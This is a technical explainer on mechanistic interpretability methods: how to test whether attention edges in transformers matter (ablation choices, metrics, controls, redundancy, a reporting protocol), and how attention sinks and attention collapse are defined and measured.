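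Bugs like this are easy to catch with a test. Huang's code checks that the intervention zeroes exactly the intended slice and leaves the projection's other inputs unchanged, and that the original output returns when the intervention is switched off. An equivalent test for an edge would check that the receiver's chosen input changed only by the difference in the sender's output, plus any effect through MLP routes that the experimenter deliberately left open.

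Tests of whole circuits have a similar problem. Many studies choose particular edges but then keep *all* the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the chosen edges. For the edges that ACDC selected under all of their prompt conditions, accuracy was between 12% and 62% at edge level and between 51% and 99% at source level. The largest gap was 85 percentage points, in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The complete circuits in that model already scored 88% at edge level, so their gap could be at most 12 points. Still, a source-level score can make a set of edges look sufficient when most of the information travelled along edges outside it.

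### A fair replacement

Zero is an unusual value for a head's output, and later components may never have received it in training. A large effect could then reflect damage to the model, not the loss of particular information. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their copying circuits with three replacements for every edge outside the circuit:

| Replacement outside the circuit | Accuracy of the circuit |
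|---|---|
| Value from the corrupted prompt | 42% to 96% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 14% to 68% |
| Zero, models of 410 million parameters and up | below 0.5% |

All three rows use the same circuits and the same task. An experimenter who used only zero ablation would conclude that the circuits in the larger models do nothing, while one who used corrupted values would conclude that they do nearly everything.

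The comparison is somewhat unfair to zero ablation. ACDC selected these edges using corrupted values, so the circuits fit that replacement best. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes more than 90% of the edges in each of the larger models, which is a much larger change than zeroing one edge. The collapse is a strong reason not to judge a circuit's sufficiency by zero ablation, but it is weaker evidence against zeroing a single edge.

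Mean ablation also has limits. In the three largest models, the shared core kept between 12% and 51% accuracy with corrupted values, but 0.5% or less with mean values.

A value from a matched prompt is the most natural replacement, but if the corrupted prompt has a rival answer, the new value both removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for the wrong one. Suppose an edge normally adds 1 to the logit of "Mary", but its corrupted value adds 1 to the logit of "John" instead. The logit difference falls by 2, although removing the edge's contribution would lower it by only 1. Using random names in the corrupted prompt avoids this, but makes the prompt less closely matched.

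*Optimal ablation for interpretability* optimises the replacement by fitting one constant for each sender and using it on all of that sender's ablated edges. Zhang and colleagues search without corrupted prompts. They compute how the loss on several paraphrases of a prompt would respond to changes in the model's weights, find the directions that the paraphrases share, and rank heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as those from attribution patching, or better. But the method ranks components rather than edges, and the evaluation still replaces the top-ranked components with activations from corrupted prompts.

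No single replacement activation is correct for every question. A conclusion about whether an edge is live is more secure when two replacements agree on it. If they disagree, the result reflects the choice of replacement as much as the edge.

### A metric with room to move

Huang measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on two tasks. The model got 0.0% of simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but an ablation could halve the probability of the right word without changing the score, as long as that word remained the model's top prediction.

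The log-probability of the right answer avoids both problems. It averaged −7.44 on addition and −0.83 on copying, the latter corresponding to a probability of about 44%. The model was almost always right on the copying prompts but far from certain, so the probability of the right answer could drop considerably before accuracy fell.

A floor can also hide differences between edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each copying circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy was exactly 0% in 69 of 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the others. Those edges are clearly necessary as a set, but a score of zero can't show whether removing half of them would have had the same effect.

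A continuous metric can fail in other ways. KL divergence responds to any change in the output, including a change in the relative odds of two wrong words, so an edge can count as live even if it is irrelevant to the right answer. Barez and colleagues also warn about normalised scores, which divide an effect by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. If the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 2.9 on the corrupted one, an effect of 0.05 counts as 50%. Such scores can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

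The metric should therefore match the claim. For a claim about choosing "Mary" over "John", the appropriate metric is the logit difference, with the two logits also reported separately to check for general damage.

### A matched control

Large models have so many edges that some will pass any test by chance. The graph for Pythia-410M has 80,581 edges. If none of them had any effect, about 4,000 would still count as live under a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

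Huang replied by choosing heads on one half of the prompts and measuring them on the other. The five heads with the largest effects on the first half lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on the second half, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029. Another 1,000 sets, matched to the chosen heads by layer, averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412.

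These heads matter for copying, but they may matter for much else too. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where their outputs are available to nearly every later component. Huang tested whether the damage was specific to copying by subtracting each set's effect on the addition task from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads, with a p-value of 0.078 against random sets. In a larger rerun with 500 prompts, the difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. DistilGPT2 did show a specific effect, but for GPT-2 small, Huang claims only that the heads' effect replicates and exceeds the controls.

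Manvi and Tajreen scored attention links by the attention weight times the length of the value vector, traced the highest-scoring links back from the answer, and switched them off. On an induction task in GPT-2 small, this lowered the logit of the right answer by 4.42, compared with 0.09 for random sets with the same number of links. But the control matched only the number of links. Most random links carry very little attention weight, so switching off the chosen set removed far more attention than the control did. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge this and say they haven't measured how much a better control would shrink the gap.

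A good control edge connects the same layers, feeds the same kind of input (query, key or value), and changes the receiver's input by a similar amount when patched. A second control replaces the sender's output without changing the relevant information, for example by using the output from a prompt with different wording but the same answer in the same position. Causal scrubbing, which Barez and colleagues describe, applies this idea to whole hypotheses. It swaps in activations from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks that the behaviour persists. If a harmless swap has as large an effect as the corrupted one, the edge fails the test.

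Manvi and Tajreen's method almost always picked out heads 4.11, 5.5 and 5.8, which are known parts of GPT-2 small's induction circuit. None of the three is among Huang's top five. This may be because the model has several induction heads, so losing any one of them makes little difference.

### When either edge suffices, and when both are needed

Suppose two edges, $a$ and $b$, feed the same receiver. Each equals 1 when it carries its clean message and 0 when it carries the corrupted one, and the metric ranges from 0 to 1. In an OR gate either edge is enough, and in an AND gate the receiver needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, in which each edge contributes its own share. The table shows how much the metric changes when an experimenter noises or denoises the edges.

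| Gate | Noise one edge | Noise both | Denoise one edge | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The score $s(e)$ at the start of this section is a noising score, so neither edge of an OR gate counts as live, even though the behaviour disappears when both are noised. A denoising score misses both edges of an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising for AND gates and denoising for OR gates, but an experimenter rarely knows in advance which kind of gate is present.

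A greedy search such as ACDC keeps only the edge of an OR gate that it tests last, because it has already discarded the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes a similar result for AND gates, where a greedy denoising search finds only one of the two edges.

Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with OR gates in an appendix to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the paper that introduced ACDC. They built a one-layer transformer with two heads that computes

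$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With $x = y = 1$ the output is 1, and it stays 1 if either input drops to 0. None of the three search methods they studied identified both inputs. Gradients taken at the clean run don't help, because the output is flat there and both inputs get an attribution score of zero.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes searching for edges with both noising and denoising, then comparing the results. Edges that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, those that appear only under denoising belong to OR gates, and those that appear under both belong to ADDER gates. This works well if the experimenter tests each edge separately. A greedy denoising search can keep one edge of an AND gate, and that edge would then appear in both sets of results and be misclassified as part of an ADDER gate.

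Noising two edges together gives a more direct answer. The quantity

$$s(\{a,b\}) - s(a) - s(b)$$

is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER in the table. Testing every pair isn't practical, since the 28,512 possible edges between heads in GPT-2 small form about 406 million pairs. The test is useful once an experimenter suspects that two particular edges do the same job.

### Backup heads and self-repair

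The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a measured case of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads that copy the name into the answer, the logit difference fell by 5%, which still left "Mary" about 29 times as likely as "John". Judged by this knockout alone, the three heads would seem to contribute almost nothing.

What happened is better described as self-repair than as an OR gate. In self-repair, a backup head increases its contribution after another head fails, whereas both pathways in an OR gate already supply the message on the clean run, giving the receiver more than it needs. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues' name for self-repair, the Hydra effect. They also cite a case closer to an OR gate, from work by Dutta and colleagues on Llama-2 7B. During step-by-step reasoning, several pathways wrote the answer at the same time, each drawing on a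 different part of the text.

Whether self-repair affects an edge's score depends on which components receive the change. Patching the path from a name-copying head to the logits leaves the backup heads unaffected. Patching an edge *into* the name-copying head changes the head's output for every component that receives it. Backup heads can then compensate, and the score understates how much the edge normally contributes.

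The experimenter can separate the two quantities by repeating the patch with the later heads frozen at their clean outputs. The frozen patch measures what the edge contributes when the later heads can't adjust, and the unfrozen patch measures what the model loses when they can. If the first effect is large and the second is near zero, the edge is in use but replaceable.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

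Redundancy on a larger scale means that a model can have many equally good circuits for the same behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the words in their copying prompts from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of the five Pythia models, with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

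Two circuits from different bands in the same model shared between 37% and 76% of their combined edges on average, only slightly less than the 38% to 79% shared by two circuits from the same band. Many edges appeared in the circuits for just one band, which might suggest that the model uses them specifically for rare or common words.

Tests of function gave little support to that conclusion:

- A band's own edges, on their own, achieved 0% accuracy, and about nine in ten of them appeared in only one of the three extractions.
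- Adding them to the shared core helped on the other bands between 81% and 97% as much as on their own.
- Edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the shared core and the full circuits, in every model above 70 million parameters.
- A circuit extracted from one set of prompts did as well on another set from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

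To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In the six models that demonstrably used different components for the two rules, the circuits shared only 21% of their edges, and the edges for one rule did not help with the other.

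The copying circuits may not be perfectly interchangeable. A band's own edges helped that band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than they helped the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the use of corrupted values, because the advantage is not statistically significant under mean ablation. But in the three largest models, the gap under mean ablation is wider, at about 5 to 7 points, though noisier. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all positions together, so the tests could miss two bands using the same edge at different positions.

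If ACDC leaves out an edge, it may be only because the search kept a substitute. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. They don't claim to have shown that the model contains several independent routes. Showing that would require disabling several of the circuits together, as with the two edges of an OR gate.

### A protocol for claiming that an edge is live

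1. Name the sender, the receiver, the input (query, key or value) and the token position. State whether routes through MLPs stay open.
2. Fix the prompts, replacement, metric and threshold before measuring. Choose candidate edges on one set of prompts and test them on another, and report how many edges the search covered.
3. Patch the edge with its own clean value and confirm that the output doesn't change. Then confirm that the real patch alters only the intended input.
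4. Check that the clean and corrupted runs are far apart on a continuous metric, and that neither is at a floor or ceiling.
5. Compare the score with those of edges matched by layer, input type and size of change, and with a harmless replacement from a prompt that has the same answer.
6. Repeat the test with a second replacement and in the denoising direction. Noise the edge together with any likely substitutes, and measure it with later heads frozen and unfrozen.
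7. Report the score with its uncertainty and its spread across prompts, and limit the claim to the behaviour, prompts and replacement tested. If the score is no larger than the control's, report that the test found no effect. Call the edge dead only if it also has no effect under denoising and when its likely substitutes are disabled.

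## What an attention sink is and how it is measured

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention regardless of the text's content. Many of the heads whose edges an experimenter might test put most of their attention weight on such a position, even though it has no bearing on the task. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of over 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a sink must also contribute little information, so high attention alone is not enough. Most published measures cover only the attention, so they can't distinguish a sink from an important first token.

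### From separator tokens to the first token

Researchers described the pattern several years before it had a name. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a Google model in which tokens can attend in both directions. BERT's input begins with a special classification token, and a separator token follows each of its two passages. In 1,000 Wikipedia segments, the separators received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Most segments had 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given the two separators about 1/64 of the attention. Heads in earlier layers favoured the classification token, and those in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas.

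Clark and colleagues doubted the explanation that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. Heads at the separator positions put more than 90% of their attention on separators, so they collected little from the words. Clark and colleagues also calculated how sensitive BERT's training loss was to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators made almost no difference to the loss.

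Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, where the first token received 57% of all attention. Some heads gave it more than 97%. Their Wikipedia sentences averaged 27.7 tokens. In a 28-token sentence, a head that split each token's attention evenly between that token and all earlier ones would give the first token about 14% of its total attention. They called this pattern "null attention" and left it out of the rest of their analysis.

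Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 while trying to reduce memory use in long conversations. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones would limit the storage. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in Llama-2-13B, its perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Keeping the first four tokens and 1,020 recent ones lowered perplexity to 5.40. When line breaks replaced those first four tokens, perplexity was 5.60, so the model needed tokens in the opening positions, but which tokens they were hardly mattered.

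### Telling a sink from a useful first token

Suppose a prompt for the name task begins "Mary and John went to the store", with "Mary" in the first position. If a name-copying head attends strongly to that position, it may be retrieving the answer or it may have nothing to copy, and the attention weight looks the same in both cases.

An experimenter can separate the two by putting another token before "Mary". A head that copies the name will then attend to the second position, while attention to a sink will stay on the first. The experimenter can also keep the position and change the token, as Xiao and colleagues did with line breaks.

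GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, changed the two separately. When they zeroed the token embedding at the first position and kept the position vector, average attention to that position went from 0.563 to 0.561. When they instead replaced the first position vector with the second, it fell to 0.017. In GPT-2 small, the sink therefore depends on the position vector and hardly at all on the token.

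These figures are averages, and a head can attend to the first position for different reasons at different times. The idealised induction head described earlier puts 91% of its attention there at one token and 8% at another. The label "sink head" describes its average behaviour on a set of texts, which may include few of the tokens where it performs induction.

Vig and Belinkov measured how much a head's attention depends on content by comparing its map on each text with its average map $\bar{A}$:

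$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum |A_{i,j} - \bar{A}_{i,j}|}{2\sum A_{i,j}}$$

The sums run over all texts and all pairs of positions. A head that attends purely by position scores 0, and higher scores indicate more dependence on the text. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which attends to the previous token, scored 0.004. These scores exclude attention to the first token, so they describe only how each head distributes the remaining weight. To look for sinks, one would calculate the score on the full attention map. A low score together with large weights in the first column would indicate a head that attends heavily to the first position in almost every text.

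### Counting sink heads

The most explicit metric comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues, in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they average the attention to position $k$ over every query that can see it:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. The head counts as a sink head for position $k$ if this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The sink rate is the share of all heads that do so, in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads:

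$$\text{sink rate at position } k = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon}{L \times H}$$

Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$.

BOS mass is a head's average attention to the first position, whether or not a BOS token is there. Averaged over all queries, it equals $\alpha_1$. Ran-Milo and colleagues average only over the second half of the queries, because early queries have few other positions to attend to. Take a head with four tokens and these attention rows:

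- first query: [1]
- second query: [0.9, 0.1]
- third query: [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]
- fourth query: [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1]

| Queries included | Calculation | BOS mass |
|---|---|---|
| All | (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 4 | 0.85 |
| All except the first | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 | 0.80 |
| Second half | (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 | 0.75 |

The first row adds a 1 to the sum for every head in every causal model, so it carries no information about the head.

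Similar published figures may rest on different measurement choices. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured 0.563 in GPT-2 small, close to Vig and Belinkov's 57%, but they used inputs of exactly 40 tokens and left out the first three layers and the last one, where sinks are weaker. Leaving out those layers raises the average, while leaving out the early queries lowers it.

Sink rate and mean BOS mass can also rank two models in opposite orders. If every head in one model has a BOS mass of 0.35, the model's sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 is 100% and its mean mass is 0.35. If half the heads in another model have a mass of 0.95 and the rest have 0.05, that model has a lower sink rate (50%) but a higher mean mass (0.50).

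The order of averaging and thresholding also matters. Suppose a head has a BOS mass of 0.50 on half the texts and 0.05 on the others. If the experimenter averages over texts first, the mean is 0.275 and the head falls below the threshold. If the experimenter applies the threshold to each text and then averages the results, as Gu and colleagues do, the head counts as half a sink head.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures sinks without a threshold by counting how often the first token gets more attention than any other position. In GPT-2 Medium, this happened in 76% of query–head pairs, and the first token received 52% of all attention. The 76% figure doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so a row of [0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24] counts as much as one of [0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01].

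### Length and threshold

A head with no preference at all can pass as a sink head if the text is short. Under uniform attention, query $i$ gives each visible position a weight of $1/i$, so the first position's average is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i}$$

| Tokens | Uniform attention, all queries | Uniform attention, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
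| 40 | 0.11 | 0.034 |
| 64 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

At a threshold of 0.3, a head that attends uniformly counts as a sink head in any text of up to nine tokens, and many prompts used in circuit analysis are not much longer than that. Averaging over only the second half of the queries lowers this uniform baseline, but it still depends on text length. GPT-2 small's value of 0.563 is still clearly above the baseline, at more than 16 times the 0.034 expected from uniform attention at 40 tokens.

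Gu and colleagues found that the sink rates of trained models also tend to fall as texts get longer, especially at stricter thresholds. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and they chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict but not very sensitive to length.

A different criterion in the survey by Su and colleagues has the opposite relation to length. It adds up all the attention a token receives and calls the token a sink if the total exceeds $\tau$ times the average for all tokens. The survey gives 1,000 as an example of $\tau$. Each query distributes a total weight of one, so the average token receives exactly one unit. In a text of $T$ tokens, the first token can receive at most $T$ units, so no text shorter than 1,000 tokens can contain a sink at this threshold. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the first token would need an average weight above about 0.49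 across queries. At 4,096 tokens, 0.25 would be enough.

Comparing two sink rates requires knowing the text length and threshold used for each. For BOS mass, the comparison requires the text length and the range of queries. It also helps to report the value for uniform attention next to the measured one.

### Entropy and the size of the value vector

Attention entropy measures how widely a query spreads its attention:

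$$E_i = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\ln A_{i,j}$$

The entropy of an attention distribution is 0 when one position gets all the weight and $\ln i$ when $i$ positions share it equally. In BERT's last layer, Clark and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.89 for attention from the classification token, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) describes a sink as an attention row with nearly all its weight on one token, and hence low entropy. But low entropy doesn't show which token gets the weight. The row [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1], which attends mostly to the first token, has the same entropy (0.94) as [0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1], which attends mostly to the previous token. Low entropy is also used as a sign of attention collapse, a term that itself has several meanings.

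For this reason, Vig and Belinkov removed the first token before calculating entropy and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. They also excluded queries that gave the first token over 90% of their attention, since the small remaining weights would have had too much influence. With the first token removed, [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] becomes three equal weights with an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three positions, because the head has no preference among the other tokens. The original entropy is lower because the head concentrates on the first token. Both values are correct, so researchers should state whether a reported entropy includes the sink.

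None of these measures accounts for the value vectors the head moves. One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, as Manvi and Tajreen did when scoring attention links. Suppose the value vector at the first position has length 0.05 and the other three have length 1. The row [0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1] then gives contributions of 0.035, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first position receives 70% of the attention but contributes only about 10% of the weighted total.

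Value vectors at the sink are often small. Gu and colleagues found this in models from the Llama, GPT-2, Mistral and Pythia families, even though the hidden state at the first position is unusually large. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, cites evidence that weighting attention by vector size reduces the share assigned to BERT's special tokens. Measuring the vector after the output matrix $W_O$ would be more exact, because $W_O$ can stretch or shrink it. Even then, large contributions from different positions can cancel each other.

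### Natural, random and repeated text

The kind of ordinary text matters little. Gu and colleagues compared 17 domains, including legal documents, source code and emails, and found almost no difference in sink rate at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3. Small differences appeared at 0.4. Artificial inputs had a much larger effect:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
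| GPT-2 XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

Sinks still appear when the input is random tokens, which is further evidence that they don't depend on the meaning of the text. But the sink rate in Mistral-7B drops by 22 percentage points, so a rate measured on ordinary prose may not apply to the random sequences that researchers use to find induction heads.

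The zeros have a mathematical explanation. The Mistral and Llama models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, and they don't add position vectors to the embeddings. If every token is the same, every position therefore starts with the same hidden state and the same value vector. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights, so each head writes the same output at every position. The MLP then receives the same input at every position, so the hidden states remain identical and the same argument applies at the next layer.

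All positions therefore keep the same hidden state as the first one throughout the model. This includes its massive activations, the few very large coordinates that normally set a sink apart. Every token now has the properties of a sink, and they share the attention that the first token would have received alone. In a model with no position encoding of any kind, query $t$ would give each token exactly $1/t$, as in the uniform case above. For rotary encoding, Gu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the weight of any single token:

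$$A_{t,i} \le \frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1}$$

where $\xi$ is the product of the lengths of the query and the key. The limit approaches zero as the text grows, but slowly if $\xi$ is large. With $\xi = 5$ it is still 0.997 at 64 tokens. The proof thus guarantees dispersal only in sufficiently long texts, and the measured zeros show that it happens in these three models in practice.

On repeated tokens, the heads still attend to sink-like tokens, but no single position gets enough attention to pass the threshold. The sink rate of 0% therefore doesn't mean that the heads have begun to do useful work.

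GPT-2 XL is an exception because its learned position vectors make the repeated tokens differ. When Gu and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens in a repeated sequence, the sink rate at the first position fell from 62.28% to 1.44%, and the rate at the fifth became 57.63%.

### Sinks at later positions

A measurement restricted to the first token can miss a sink completely. Gu and colleagues trained small models in which one fixed token always occupied the second or third position. The sink rate was 69% or 70% at the fixed token and zero at the first position. For another model, they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones. The sink moved mainly to the second position, where the rate was 14.08%, compared with 1.98% at the first.

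Sinks also occur later in the text in widely used models, often at full stops, line breaks and other tokens with little meaning. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Primary sinks form in the same early layer as the sink at the BOS token and last through the rest of the network. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first and eleventh tokens are both primary sinks. Secondary sinks form mostly in the middle layers, attract less attention and can disappear before the output.

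Their main example is DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model. In one long answer to a mathematics problem, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 behaved like ordinary tokens until layer 22. After that layer, their hidden states became very large and pointed in nearly the same direction as the BOS token's, while their keys and values shrank. Across such tokens, the effect lasted anywhere from 2 to 22 layers.

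Wong and colleagues first located sinks by their attention weights. After noticing the shared direction, they switched to a quicker test, which labels a token as a sink at a given layer if the cosine similarity between its hidden state and the BOS token's is above 0.95. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. This test doesn't measure how much attention a token attracts, so they measure that separately by averaging $\alpha_k$ over all the heads in a layer.

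Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks in the Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ models, including the math versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, but none in Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Mathstral or CodeLlama. The sinks were weak or absent in the small general-purpose Qwen2 models but clearer in versions with extra mathematical training. Wong and colleagues suggest that the sinks support reasoning, but leave open their effect on the model's answers. They also found that attention to the BOS token is weakest in the middle layers, where secondary sinks appear. The secondary sinks may compensate for that decline, but so far the only evidence is that the two coincide.

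A test on 64 tokens can't detect a sink that first appears at position 1120. Even in short texts, a threshold can miss sinks when a head has several. If 25% of a head's attention goes to each of three sinks, they receive 75% in total, but none passes a threshold of 0.3. To measure the total attention that goes to sinks, an experimenter should first identify all the sink positions and then add up their weights for each query.

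### Adding or omitting the BOS token

When the input starts with a BOS token, that token usually becomes the sink and the first word is an ordinary token. Without a BOS token, the first word often becomes the sink, so in a prompt that begins with "Mary", the hidden state at "Mary" may no longer represent the name in the form that later components normally use.

Some models depend on a particular starting token more than others. Xiao and colleagues point out that Llama 2's training data had a start marker before each paragraph but was then cut into chunks, so most training sequences began with an arbitrary token. They think this is why Llama-2-7B relies on several opening positions. In their memory test, its perplexity was 11.88 with one initial token kept and 9.59 with four. They also trained a small model with a dedicated learnable token at the start of every sequence. Keeping that token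 alone gave a perplexity of 18.01, and removing it raised perplexity to 1,235. If a model like this is run without its usual first token, the measurements reflect impaired performance.

Unless the user specifies otherwise, the software's defaults determine whether a prompt begins with a BOS token. TransformerLens adds one when it receives text, including for GPT-2, but not when it receives a list of token numbers. Hugging Face's Transformers library follows each model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add a BOS token by default, but the Llama 2 and Llama 3 tokenizers do. The nnsight library loads Hugging Face tokenizers, so it uses their settings. Users can override these defaults, and developers can change them between versions, so experimenters should print the token list and report how it begins.

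It is easy to add the BOS token twice by mistake, by passing text that already contains it to software that adds another. In a model with rotary encoding, the argument about repeated tokens applies to this pair, so both copies have the same hidden state at every layer. They can then split the attention that a single sink would receive. A head that would have given 50% of its attention to a single BOS token might give about 25% to each copy and fall below the 0.3 threshold.

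Even a correctly added BOS token shifts every other token one position to the right. TransformerLens adds a BOS token to GPT-2 prompts by default, but Hugging Face's library does not, so researchers who patch position 3 of the same prompt in both will patch different tokens.

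## The different meanings of attention collapse

Researchers use "attention collapse" and similar names for at least six phenomena. Some concern the attention weights of a single head, and others concern the similarity between layers or the tokens' hidden states. A head can count as collapsed under one definition and be at the opposite extreme under another.

| Phenomenon | What the measurement covers | Sign of collapse |
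|---|---|---|
| Fixation on one position | One head's attention weights | BOS mass near 1 |
| Entropy collapse | Attention weights during training | Entropy near zero, with unstable training |
| Similar maps across layers | Attention maps from two layers | Cosine similarity near 1 |
| Degenerate maps | One head's attention matrix | Approximate rank near 1 |
| Rank collapse | Hidden states of all tokens | Every state close to the average |
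| Representational collapse | Hidden states at the last two positions | Distance near zero as the context grows |

### Two collapsed heads that do opposite things

Suppose four tokens have the values 0.1, 2, 4 and 6. The first value is small, as values at a sink usually are. One head always attends to the first token. Another spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. A third attends to the previous token, except at the first position, where it attends to the first token itself.

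| Head | Mean entropy | Rank of attention matrix | Outputs | Change in outputs if the second value rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Uniform | 0.79 | 4 | 0.1, 1.05, 2.03, 3.03 | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 |
| Previous token | 0 | 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

The first head has the lowest possible entropy and passes on nothing about the other three tokens, while the uniform head has the highest and blends all the values so far at each position. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) uses "collapsed" for the uniform kind, which in an image model keeps the average of the patches and removes the differences between them. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, uses the word for heads that attend almost entirely to the first token. A fix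 for one kind could worsen the other, because spreading a sink head's attention more evenly makes it mix the values more.

The sink head mixes so little information between tokens only because the model adds its output to the residual stream. If the output replaced the hidden state, every token would become a copy of the first.

The previous-token head also has zero entropy, yet it carries different content to each position. Low entropy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a head matters. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found an example in a transformer that makes predictions from tabular data. Two heads in its first layer had the same low entropy, 0.22 on a scale where uniform attention scores 1. On a task that combined multiplication and addition, disabling one had about five times the effect of disabling any other head in the model,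 while disabling the second had almost no effect.

### Entropy collapse during training

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) describe a training failure in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. They tracked attention entropy, averaged over all queries, heads and examples, and found that it often fell sharply when the loss began to oscillate or diverge. In a Vision Transformer, which treats image patches as tokens, doubling the usual learning rate drove entropy to near zero and training diverged.

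One experiment tested whether concentrated attention can cause training instability by making all the attention scores ten times larger partway through training. Doing this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, pushed attention entropy to near zero and made training unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though its final accuracy was lower than without the intervention.

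They also proved how low entropy can go. Let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of $W_K W_Q^\top$ times that of $XX^\top$, where $X$ contains the inputs to the layer. With $T$ tokens and $g = \sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}$,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) \ge \ln\!\big(1+(T-1)e^{-g}\big) + \frac{(T-1)\,g\,e^{-g}}{1+(T-1)e^{-g}}$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of a row in which one score exceeds all the others by $g$. For 64 tokens, it is 4.16 at $\sigma=0$ (uniform attention), 1.80 at $\sigma=5$ and 0.03 at $\sigma=10$. Large weights allow very low entropy but don't guarantee it.

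Their remedy divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies the result by one learned number. A standard Vision Transformer diverged under seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. With the remedy, it converged under all eight, even without the usual layer normalisation.

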